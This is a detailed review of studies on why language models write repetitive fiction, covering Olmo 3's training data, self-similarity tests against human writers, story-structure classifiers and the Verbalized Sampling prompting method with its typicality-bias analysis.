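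The other two comparisons use the training data of Olmo 3, the only one of the four models whose developer has published it. The base model learned from about 3.9 billion documents, and the researchers trained a classifier to find the fiction among them. In a test, the classifier caught 98% of the fiction, but only 75% of the passages it labelled as fiction were fiction. Errors of that size could dilute a word's frequency somewhat but could not hide a difference of several hundredfold. The same classifier found 78,958 stories in the post-training data.

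| Occurrences per million words | Elias | Elara | lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published novels | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Reddit stories | 1.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |
| Stories written by Olmo 3 | 893 | 6,626 | 1,959 |

The post-training stories contain far more Eliases and Elaras than the other sources do. Even so, Olmo 3 uses the name Elara about 61 times as often as those stories do, and the word "lighthouse" about 194 times as often.

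Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, or 3.9%, contain any of the eleven words. The share rises from one stage to the next:

| Stage | Stories | With a core word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

(The stage counts add up to 3,010, slightly fewer than the paper's total.) Most of the stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and only 2.6% of those contain a core word. Among stories from one set of instructions that impose several constraints at once, the share is 20.4%.

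### What the counts can explain

The core words are about three to four times as common in the preference and reinforcement-learning stories as in the SFT stories. The later stages are therefore a plausible cause of the pattern, especially since other work found that DPO reduces variety, but the counts do not establish causation.

Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the preferred answers of the DPO pairs. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, the pairs would not teach the model to favour them. The stories in the reinforcement-learning dataset are an even less direct guide to what the model learns, because at that stage it learns from stories it writes itself.

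The overall share of 3.9% may also be the wrong number to compare with the model's output. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and someone who asks for a story about a cartoon character won't get one about Elias. A better comparison for the model's response to "Write a story" would be the share of core words among answers to equally open requests, which the study doesn't report. If half of those answers featured lighthouse keepers, the model could simply be imitating them.

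Preference tuning could also turn a small share into a large one. Under the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, with β = 0.1, a type of story that made up 4% of a model's output would rise to 88% if it earned about half a point more reward than other stories. A mild preference would be enough, since half a point corresponds to raters choosing that type in 63% of comparisons. Hamilton and Mimno didn't test whether the people or models who judged Olmo 3's training pairs had such a preference.

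Two experiments could help identify the cause. One would send the same five prompts to Olmo 3's base, SFT and DPO versions to see at which stage the lighthouse appears. The other would retrain the model without the 3,053 stories. The study did neither, since it sampled only the finished model. Other models wrote many of the training stories, and even a clear result would not explain why those models write about lighthouses.

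In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) credit the study with more than it found when they call it "an end-to-end attribution of a slop pattern to its source training documents". ("Slop" is a common insult for low-quality machine-made text.) The study identified documents that contain the words, but it didn't show that those documents produced the habit.

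Its abstract encourages the stronger reading by saying that the words occur in preference data that all current models have probably used, but Hamilton and Mimno could inspect only Olmo 3's data. Model families also lose the most variety at different stages, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), so Olmo 3 may not be representative of the other three.

### Are lighthouse stories what safety training leaves?

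Many of Olmo 3's post-training stories contain adult material, crude humour or copyrighted characters, yet the finished model rarely writes such things. Hamilton and Mimno conjecture that alignment training may teach models to avoid this material, so that mild stories about an old lighthouse keeper remain. They leave the question of cause to future work.

This could explain why fan fiction is so common in the training data and so rare in the output. It explains the lighthouse much less well, because a story about a vineyard or a bus driver is just as harmless. Suppose safety training only removed unsuitable stories, and the model reproduced the rest in proportion. For the 3,053 stories with a core word to make up 88.3% of what remained, safety training would have to remove all but about 400 of the other 75,900, or more than 99% of them. It is hard to believe that so many were unsuitable.

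Models also reuse names in text where avoiding adult content would not explain the repetition. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* covers research from Samsung and the University of Warsaw on two invented people, Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, who appear in hundreds of AI-generated documents as volcano experts, podcast hosts and academic co-authors.

A University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill study of fictional characters contains no claim that AI safety policies are a main reason for stereotyped characters and happy endings. It may seem to support the conjecture because a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI 小说洞察* (2026), attributes that claim to the researchers.

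Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected 200 human stories from Reddit for *CASPER in the Machine*. They used a Llama model to infer a prompt that could have led to each story, then had eight models, most of them from 2024, write 4,400 stories from these prompts. Their classification system, CASPER, then used a language model to label each protagonist on eight pairs of opposites from literary theory, such as complex or simple and transparent or opaque.

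The typical human and machine protagonists differed on only one pair. Most of the machine-written characters reached a clear resolution, while most of the human-written ones were left with something unsettled. Brei and colleagues use "play it safe" to mean that the models tie up loose ends. They didn't compare models with and without safety training, and a tidy ending is not the same as a harmless one, since a gruesome thriller can end with every question answered.

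The researchers asked for "a complete short story", and that wording may account for part of the result. They checked whether the word "creative" in the prompt affected the characters, but report no such check for "complete". The classifier is also unreliable on endings. In a test on 100 stories, it labelled 25% of protagonists as resolved, while human annotators labelled 41% that way. The finding is useful evidence of a conventional habit in these models, but it has no bearing on whether safety training produced the lighthouse keeper.

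### A default is not a range

Five thousand answers to requests like "Write a story" show what a model does by default, when the user has specified nothing. Its range is everything it can write across all possible prompts. A model could answer every such request with the same story and still write in a hundred different styles when asked. If a user asks for a wise frog in a cathedral, the lighthouse probably won't appear. Hamilton and Mimno mention in a footnote that more complex prompts led to similar behaviour, but they give no figures.

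The test also has no direct human equivalent, because a writer would remember yesterday's lighthouse story, while the model starts each request with no record of the last. A fair comparison would be with thousands of people who each wrote one story on request. The novels and Reddit stories can show that the core words are rare in human fiction, but not how much people's stories would vary if they were all written from the same five prompts.

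The researchers chose small models to keep the cost down. They say that large and small models of the same family tell stories alike, but they present no data on this, and all their prompts were in English. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Most of the stories had to include five given pictures or words in order. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most frequent names in all four languages. Leo accounted for 16.6% of the characters in the French stories, compared with 0.7% of births in the French civil register. Models therefore reuse some names across languages, even when given a modest amount of instruction, though most of their other favourite names varied from language to language.

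The stories are somewhat less repetitive when users specify more. Stories written without the five pictures or words were more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.312, compared with 0.271 for stories written with them.

When the researchers banned each model's 20 most frequent names, the chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to about 1.6%. Most of the remaining matches involved names that became common under the ban, such as Hemlock in Gemma's stories. The ban also made the names less natural, as the share of English-language characters with a name found in official records dropped from 52% to 20%.

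A more elaborate method reduced the chance of a match to 0.4%. The model wrote each story with blanks for the names and suggested five sets of names, and a separate program chose a set while keeping count of the names already used. A closely related version of the method lowered the average similarity in meaning between stories by only 0.013. Repeated names are easy to measure and remove, but removing them leaves most of the similarity between stories.

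## Ten models compared with human writers on the same prompts

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared models with human writers on 44 premises from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts. For each premise, the study used two human stories of 200 to 300 words, each with at least 100 upvotes. The two stories appeared within 15 minutes of each other, so the second author had little time to read the first and write something different.

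Ten models then wrote two stories for each premise. Four were large models from leading developers: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Three were open models of around 30 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Olmo 3.1 and Qwen3. The other three were versions of the smaller Olmo 3, taken after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The study leaves out Olmo 3's base version, which failed to write coherent stories or keep to the word limit, so it can't show what SFT changed.

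### Which story is closer?

People disagree a good deal when they rate creativity, so Thennal and Hatzel set a narrower task. A judge reads a reference story and two candidates, all written for the same premise, and decides which candidate is more similar to the reference. The guidelines define similarity by theme, course of events and outcome. Judges must ignore style, names, length and the particular setting.

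In the example given to the judges, the reference story is about Mara, who writes to her dead brother and puts the letter in a drawer with dozens of others she never sent. In story A, a woman's anguished letter seems to be to a lost lover, until the last line reveals that it is to her father, who died nineteen years ago. In story B, a young man writes to a friend with severe dementia and mails the letter even though she may not understand it. The correct answer in the guidelines is B, because A depends on misdirection and guilt, while B, like the reference, is simply about remembering a shared past. Even this answer is open to some doubt, since one could argue for A on the grounds that its letter is also to a dead relative.

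Two people judged each of 100 triplets, one from a group in India and one from a group in Nigeria. They agreed on 86. These triplets used six of the ten models, and 64 of them bear directly on the question:

| Reference by | Candidates by | Triplets | Judges' preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | The same model, a person | 7 | Same model, 100% |
| A model | Another model, a person | 28 | Other model, 91.1% |
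| A model | The same model, another model | 18 | Same model, 88.9% |
| A person | Another person, a model | 11 | Model, 72.7% |

The second row is solid evidence that different models tell similar stories. The last row is surprising, but it rests on only 11 triplets. The two judges agreed on all of them and chose the model's story in eight. If each choice were a coin toss, the model's story would be chosen eight or more times about one time in nine.

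### The automated run

To extend the comparison to 53,240 triplets, Thennal and Hatzel had GPT-5 summarize the theme, events and outcome of every story. Another program turned each summary into a list of numbers, and the candidate whose list was closer to the reference story's counted as more similar. This method agreed with the human judges 82% of the time, not far below their agreement with each other.

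The study's main measure, self-similarity, is the percentage of triplets in which a model's first story is more similar to its second than to another writer's story. It would be 50% if authorship made no difference. A self-similarity of 85% doesn't mean that two stories share 85% of their plot.

Self-similarity was between 80% and 90% for almost all the large and mid-sized models, though Kimi K2.5 scored 73.9%. The SFT version of the small Olmo 3 scored lowest of any model, at 62.6%. Human writers scored 30.8%, so a human story usually resembled a model's story more than it resembled another person's. When a model had written the reference, human candidates won 9.2% to 16.8% of the time.

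Comparing a model's self-similarity with the similarity between human stories isn't quite fair, because the two model stories come from one model and the two human stories come from two people. One person who answered the same premise twice might repeat themselves too. Comparing different models avoids this problem, since ten models are comparable to ten authors. Their stories still resembled one another much more than they resembled people's stories.

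The pattern was weaker but still held when all three stories in a triplet were written from different premises. Human candidates then won at most 31.9% of the time when a model wrote the reference, so some of the likeness between models doesn't depend on the premise.

### Why a human story can be closer to a model's than to another person's

A model can get this result by choosing common plots, even if it doesn't write in an especially human way. Suppose 40% of people given a premise use the obvious twist and everyone else invents something unique. Two people will tell the same story only if both use the obvious twist, which happens 16% of the time. A model that always uses it will match a randomly chosen person's story 40% of the time.

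This holds for any set of plots. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of people who choose plot *i*, two people match with probability Σ*p<sub>i</sub>*², while a model that always tells the most popular story matches a person with probability *p*<sub>max</sub>, the largest of the shares. Since the shares add up to one,

$$\sum_i p_i^2\;\le\; p_{\max}\sum_i p_i \;=\; p_{\max}$$

The model therefore matches people at least as often as they match one another, although it has no variety at all.

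Thennal and Hatzel describe the large models as converging on a "mean" narrative. The geometry of distances fits this reading. If human stories are points scattered around a centre with variance σ², the average squared distance between two of them is 2σ². The average squared distance from a human story to a model's is σ² + *s*² + *d*², where *s*² is the variance of the model's stories and *d* is the distance between the two centres. The model's story is therefore closer on average than another human story is whenever *s*² + *d*² is less than σ². Triplets can't show whether the models converge on a mean or a mode, but plots are hard to average, so it seems more likely that the models keep choosing the most popular plot.

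The distance *d* may explain why the result depends on the model. In a separate test, GPT-5 judged the triplets directly, and the researchers kept only the verdicts it marked as most confident. When the reference was human, GPT-5 picked the other person's story over the model's 6.8% of the time for the four large models, 21.6% for the mid-sized ones and 50.0% for the small Olmo versions. The small models also repeated themselves, but their plots were apparently farther from what people write.

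Thennal and Hatzel conclude that scale and post-training push models towards generic plots. But the groups also differ in developer and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. GPT-5 was also told to consider setting, tone and style, which the human judges had to ignore. Still, the large models' plots seem to sit near the middle of the human range, whereas a statistically non-human style would have to sit far from it.

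### Attempts to make the stories differ

Thennal and Hatzel tried the most direct remedy, which is to ask for a story "as different from previous stories as possible". They had the models in each group take turns, and showed each one all the earlier stories for the premise, including those by other models. A small model trained on GPT-5's verdicts judged the results. Its verdicts matched people's 77% of the time.

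Self-similarity fell, but most models remained more similar to themselves than to other models. The models' stories also remained much closer to one another than to human stories. GPT-5.2's stories were especially likely to be the closer match whatever the reference story, so the method's success depends partly on the model. But a triplet shows only which of two stories is closer to the reference, so the instruction could have moved the models' stories apart without changing which one was closer.

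The researchers next varied the sampling settings for the three small Olmo versions, trying every combination of five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and four values of top-p from 0.85 to 1.0. With top-p at 0.9, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the SFT version's self-similarity from 99.2% to 76.9%, but made little difference to the versions that had also been preference-tuned. Top-p had no consistent effect on any of the three versions.

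We would expect this once preference tuning has narrowed the distribution. The experiment only tested temperatures up to 1.0, so it shows that sharpening the distribution makes the SFT model more repetitive, but not what flattening it would do.

Letting the model reason before it writes didn't reliably reduce self-similarity either. Qwen3's self-similarity rose from 83.5% to 89.8% when it reasoned first, while the reasoning version of Olmo 3.1 scored nearly four points lower than the ordinary version. Thennal and Hatzel didn't test asking a model for several stories at once, along with the probability of each.

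### The policeman's directions

Older models already repeated plots. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 100 continuations of "Give It Up!", a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a man late for his train asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's continuations resembled that. In 50 of them the policeman says to take the second left, in 18 he says the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark.

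Xu and colleagues then devised a score for how unusual each event in a story is. They cut the story into short segments, had a model write 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point, and had GPT-4 check whether something like the event appeared in them. For segment *i* the score is

$$SG_i=-\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^j\,\log p_{i,j}}{\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\lambda^j}$$

where *p<sub>i,j</sub>* is the share of continuations written from the end of segment *j* that contain the event. The constant λ is 0.9, which gives more weight to continuations that begin early, when the model has fewer clues. An event that appears in half of the continuations scores 0.69. In one human story, neighbours find notes under their doors that read "DUCK!", and the last neighbour comes out holding one that reads "Goose". That ending scored 13.82, which is the logarithm of a million and is evidently the ceiling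 for events that never recur.

Across 100 premises from Reddit and summaries of television episodes, human stories scored well above those by GPT-4 and Llama 3. The test compared the human stories only with continuations by models, so it shows that models rarely reproduce human plots. Showing that people rarely repeat each other requires comparing human stories with one another, as Thennal and Hatzel's pairs do.

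Llama 3's stories scored only 0.6 to 1.6 points higher when GPT-4 wrote the alternatives, while the gap between Llama 3 and people was more than six points. The two models' stories shared many plot events, even though the models came from different companies.

Xu and colleagues also tried to raise one story's score by having GPT-4 write 100 possible segments at each step and keeping the one that scored highest. The resulting story scored 5.3 points higher than an ordinary one but took 2,000 times as many calls to the model. When the researchers compared it with 100 alternatives instead of 20, it still scored 6.4 points below the human story for the same premise.

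### The river of time

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison between models to 100 open-ended requests from real users, for things such as a motto, a product description or a metaphor about time. The main results cover 25 models, each answering every request 50 times. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

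The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of the sets of answers from a single model. Between different models it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto, word for word, for a page about wealth and self-help. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the similarity may come from shared training data or from training on other models' output, but developers keep the details secret.

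Min-p sampling discards tokens much less probable than the most probable one. At a temperature of 2.0, it reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61.2% of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

How worrying these numbers are depends on the baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues present this as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief as metaphors for time. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. Jiang's pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often,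 so a smaller effect remains.

The metaphors for time show why a comparison with human writers matters. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label 2,150 answers from the original project and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, which makes the answers look even more concentrated. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and perhaps most would do so if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues began a small pilot study to find out but dropped it because they suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models.

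The researchers also tested five ways of rewording the request on 15 models. The version that spread the embeddings most widely told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 34%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording clearly varies the language, but the evidence that it produces more ideas is weak.

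Newer models had the same problem. The 15 tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the average similarity between answers from the same model to the same request was 0.805, about the level Jiang and colleagues had reported. The test doesn't cover the stronger models released later in 2026.

### Explained themes and tidy plots

Similarity scores don't show what the stories have in common. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model infer a prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave the prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The stories averaged nearly 5,000 words, about twenty times the length of Thennal and Hatzel's. A language model then answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often the narrative jumps in time.

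| Share of stories | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Ending turns on inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Emotion shown mainly through the body | 81% | 38% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |

The models' stories also had fewer flashbacks and fewer references to specific books and authors. Their frightened characters tended to have tight chests and cold sweats, while human authors more often said that a character was afraid. This qualifies the advice to "show, don't tell", since the models show feelings and then tell the reader what the story means.

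A classifier that saw only the answers about narrative, not style, separated human stories from the models' with a score of 93.2%, where 100% is perfect. Removing clichés and purple prose from 278 Gemini stories lowered the score on those stories only from 95.5% to 93.9%, so the difference isn't only in the phrasing. The models combine ordinary habits more predictably than people do, but their plots may still fall within the human range. A classifier can also learn to recognize an individual novelist, and more than half of the human narrators explain their themes too.

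Russell and colleagues report that human stories are more unusual as well as different from the models' stories. Of the human stories, 24.7% are among the most unusual tenth of the collection, compared with 7.1% of the models' stories. The mix of stories exaggerates this gap, because the collection contains five machine-written stories for every human one, so a human story has fewer other human stories to resemble.

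Their measure of spread avoids the problem. Human stories lay on average 33.2 units from the centre of the human group, while a model's stories lay 27.4 units from the model's own centre. Combining the five models would hardly widen their spread, since their centres were only about 4.3 units apart. The models differed in some ways, for example GPT tended to use gossip as a plot device and Claude tended to write quiet endings, but all five still told stories in much the same way.

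Models can also narrow the range of styles in text that people have already written. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rephrase or correct 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT. They measured complexity by the variety of words and the distance between grammatically linked words. Where the change was statistically significant, rewriting cut the variance in complexity by 21–50%, while the meaning stayed nearly the same. The largest cut came when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose, but not significantly. All three models are now old, and the neutral request to rephrase didn't ask them to preserve the author's style.

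### When GPT-5 varied more than prize-nominated novelists

One study from June 2026 found the opposite of all this. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, wanted to know whether a model could stand in for a whole population of authors. GPT-5 wrote 2,300 first chapters of imaginary novels, and Wilkens compared them with published fiction, including 258 novels that had won or been shortlisted for major literary prizes. The figures are the average similarity between two texts of the same kind, so a lower number means more variety:

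| Genre | Human novels | GPT-5, detailed prompt | GPT-5, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize-nominated | 0.635 | 0.580 | 0.682 |
| Science fiction | 0.653 | 0.601 | 0.665 |
| Mystery | 0.647 | 0.610 | 0.657 |

With the detailed prompt, GPT-5's chapters varied more than the human novels in every genre. They varied less with the basic prompt, which asked only for the first chapter of a novel in the genre. This agrees with the other studies, which also gave their models little beyond a premise.

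The detailed prompt asked for originality and planning, and also told the model to write as a particular author. Wilkens had GPT-5 write a biography of an imaginary writer resembling each real one, and the prompt for each chapter included one of these biographies at random. One imaginary writer, much like Ian McEwan, was born in Portsmouth in 1950, grew up abroad in a military family and became known for psychologically intense stories. There were 233 biographies for the 1,400 prize-style chapters. Wilkens changed the prompt from one chapter to the next, unlike Thennal and Hatzel, who measured how much a model's output varies when the prompt stays the same.

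The variety seems to come largely from the biographies. Chapters that shared a biography had an average similarity of 0.71, even higher than with the basic prompt. Wilkens didn't test the parts of the prompt separately, so the instructions about originality may have helped too. Telling the model to write as if in a particular year between 2005 and 2016 had almost no effect on the similarity, which was 0.580 with a year and 0.581 without.

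The comparison with human writers is less reliable than the comparison between prompts. Each machine-written text was a single chapter of about 10,500 words, while each human text was a whole novel. Wilkens divided each novel into long pieces and averaged their embeddings. Averaging smooths out what is peculiar to any one piece, so it could make whole novels look more alike than chapters do. He checked that the opening of a novel resembles the rest of it, but a fairer test would compare the openings of the human novels with one another.

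The embeddings also reflect subject, form and style together, while Thennal and Hatzel's judges considered only plot. Chapters by imaginary authors from different countries and decades could differ widely in setting and still share the habits that Russell and colleagues found.

GPT-5's fiction still differed from human fiction despite the added variety. The average similarity between a GPT-5 chapter and a prize-nominated novel was 0.541, lower than the similarity within either group. The chapters used "not", the present tense, and words about writing, such as "sentence" and "paper", far more often than the novels did. A detailed prompt can draw a much wider range out of a model than its default stories suggest, but in this experiment someone first had to supply 233 different authors, all modelled on real people.

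## Verbalized Sampling and the raters' preference for familiar text

Wilkens widened GPT-5's range by supplying 233 imaginary authors. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a prompt that needs no such material. The user asks the model for several responses at once, along with the probability of each. The prompt is based on their theory that tuned models repeat themselves because raters tend to prefer the more familiar of two texts of equal quality, a habit they call typicality bias. The prompt could work even if the theory is wrong, so the two need separate tests.

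### Measuring the bias

Psychologists have found that people like things they have encountered before and judge easily read statements to be truer and better. Zhang and colleagues suppose that these tendencies also affect raters' judgments. They measure a text's familiarity by the probability a base model assigns to it.

Verbalized Sampling takes its main evidence from HelpSteer, a collection of answers with separate scores for correctness and overall helpfulness. The paper uses 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and calculates each answer's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. It then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate how strongly the difference in that average predicts which answer raters found more helpful.

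The estimated weight, α, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. Each standard deviation of extra typicality raised an answer's odds of winning by 42 to 47%. With all 28,283 pairs, and correctness added as a second predictor, α was lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear answer may be more probable and more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, and this method would count the raters' preference for clarity as typicality bias. It is even less obvious what a correctness score would hold constant in fiction.

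Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and checked how often a base model gave the preferred answer a higher probability. Across five base models, the rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where chance would give 50%. This is weaker evidence because the pairs weren't matched for quality. The rates were lowest, at 51.6% to 56.4%, for people's choices between summaries. They were 57.5% to 60.2% for UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the answers. AI judges evidently show the same preference, so human psychology can't be the whole explanation.

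### From a mild preference to a narrow model

To work out what the bias does in training, Zhang and colleagues split the reward into parts:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+n(x)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here *q* is the quality of response *y* to prompt *x*, *n*(*x*) is noise that is the same for every response to one prompt, and the last term is the bonus for familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, with β again the strength of the divergence penalty, gives

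$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{q(x,y)+n(x)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The noise term multiplies every response by the same amount, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The familiarity term simplifies too, because exp((α/β) log π<sub>ref</sub>) is just π<sub>ref</sub> raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π<sub>ref</sub> already in front leaves

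$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{q(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Among responses of equal quality the last factor is the same for all, so it drops out as well and only the power remains. Suppose a model has four equally good ways to open the story about the wise frog, and α/β is 2. The power is then 3:

| Opening | Before tuning | Cubed | After rescaling |
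|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Opening A was four times as probable as D and is now 64 times as probable, although no rater thought it was better written. This process has little effect on a question with one right answer, but a request for a story has many acceptable answers, and the more familiar ones become more probable.

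The HelpSteer estimate must be divided by the response's length in tokens before it goes into this formula, because it applies to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 200 tokens, an α of 0.57 becomes 0.57/200, or about 0.003. With β = 0.1, the power is then about 1.03, whereas the undivided α would give 6.7.

The effect could still be large, because whole responses differ widely in log-probability. In HelpSteer, one standard deviation of typicality corresponded to about 0.35 points of reward (the logarithm of 1.42). If β is 0.1, that difference in reward multiplies the odds in favour of the more typical answer by about 33. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how much typicality varies among equally good stories, so the strength of the sharpening in fiction is unknown.

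### Why a higher temperature doesn't reverse it

Setting the temperature to 3 does not restore the original model. Cubing the probabilities has the same effect as a temperature of one third, so a temperature of 3 would reverse it if temperature acted on whole responses, but the program applies temperature to one token at a time.

Suppose half of a base model's frog stories begin with "Once" and always continue in the same way, while the other half begin with "Nobody" and continue in five equally likely ways. The "Once" opening has a probability of 0.5, and each of the five "Nobody" openings has 0.1. Cubing these probabilities and rescaling them gives the "Once" opening 96% and each of the others less than 1%. If the program then samples at a temperature of 3, the first word is "Once" 75% of the time rather than the original 50%.

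The loss happened because "Nobody" led to many different openings, each individually improbable. Sharpening whole responses therefore lowers the probability of a word that leaves the story open. The token-level sampler works only from the new, low probability of "Nobody", which doesn't show whether the word was rare to begin with or had five continuations that all became less likely. Raising the temperature further would bring back more of these openings, along with the nonsense words that high temperatures always let in. In practice, Thennal D K and Hatzel found that temperatures up to 1.0 made little difference to preference-tuned models.

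### The same request written two ways

An ordinary prompt might read:

> Write a 200-word story about a wise frog.

The Verbalized Sampling version would be:

> Write five 200-word stories about a wise frog. After each, give a number from 0 to 1 for how probable it is among all the stories you might write in reply.

The model might return a story in which the frog advises a prince, with a stated probability of 0.35, and another in which the frog is wrong about everything but nobody checks, with a stated probability of 0.05. The user or a program then picks one at random, either weighting the stories by these probabilities or giving each an equal chance.

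Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, so they propose prompts whose typical reply is varied. If asked for one joke, the model typically gives a stock joke. If asked for five, it gives a list that doesn't indicate whether some jokes are likelier than others. If asked for jokes with their probabilities, it should give a spread of answers like the one the base model learned.

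They also prove that such a reply could match the base model exactly, but the proof assumes that the reply lists every possible response with its correct probability. Five frog stories can't meet that condition, and the proof gives no reason to expect that a real model will supply the correct probabilities.

### The writing tests

The creative-writing tests used 100 prompts each for stories, poems and jokes, with 30 responses to every prompt. With the ordinary method, the models wrote these one at a time, and with the list methods, in six batches of five. The models included GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B, all now well behind the leading systems. The variety score was 100 minus the average percentage similarity of the responses' embeddings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality, although it was also one of the models tested.

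| Request | Story variety | Story quality | Poem variety | Joke variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 22.2 | 59.3 | 11.4 | 30.0 |
| Five responses | 29.6 | 56.9 | 18.3 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 34.7 | 56.5 | 21.9 | 62.5 |
| The same, after reasoning | 38.2 | 57.4 | 25.8 | 62.9 |
| The same, over several turns | 36.0 | 59.0 | 23.2 | 62.8 |

The standard version of Verbalized Sampling raised story variety by 12.5 points, but simply asking for five stories raised it by 7.4. Asking for a list accounts for about 60% of the gain on stories, two thirds on poems and nearly 90% on jokes. The jokes had the most room for improvement. When a model was asked in separate requests for jokes about food, drinking, the workplace, family life and cars, it began every time with the one about scientists not trusting atoms. A model that writes five jokes in one reply has the earlier ones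 in its context and can avoid repeating them.

The effect on quality depended on the model. With the standard version, scores for GPT-4.1-mini's stories dropped from 50.1 to 43.4 and DeepSeek-R1's from 63.0 to 58.2, while those for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro held steady. Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models gain 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones, but this result comes from the poems. On stories, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained no more from the standard version than their smaller counterparts did.

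All the main tests ran at a temperature of 0.7, which made the one-at-a-time baseline somewhat more repetitive than it had to be. But in a separate test on poems, Verbalized Sampling kept its advantage at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. It also worked well with changes to top-p and min-p. Longer lists gave more variety but slightly lower quality.

Users can also ask for responses that each have a probability below some limit. On all three tasks, variety generally rose as the limit fell towards 0.001. This may be the most useful version for writers, since it lets them ask directly for unusual stories.

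### Recovered variety or five variants?

Zhang and colleagues compared Verbalized Sampling with a base model using the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 and its intermediate versions. The base model's poems scored 45.4 for variety. With ordinary prompting, the score fell to 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO, while with Verbalized Sampling it stayed around 30 throughout. After DPO, Verbalized Sampling retained 66.8% of the base model's variety, compared with 23.8% for ordinary prompting.

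They describe this as recovering the base model's diversity, but the test compares only how much the poems vary. A model could produce two thirds as much variety as the base model with entirely different poems. To show recovery, they would have to check whether subjects and styles appear in about the same proportions as in the base model's output.

Average similarity also can't show whether the model has a stock list of stories. Suppose it returned the same five stories in all six batches. Only 75 of the 435 possible pairs among the 30 responses would be identical. If the five stories were very different from one another, the set would still score 83% as high on diversity as thirty different stories. Counting the distinct stories, as other researchers did for Olmo 3, would show whether the model has such a list.

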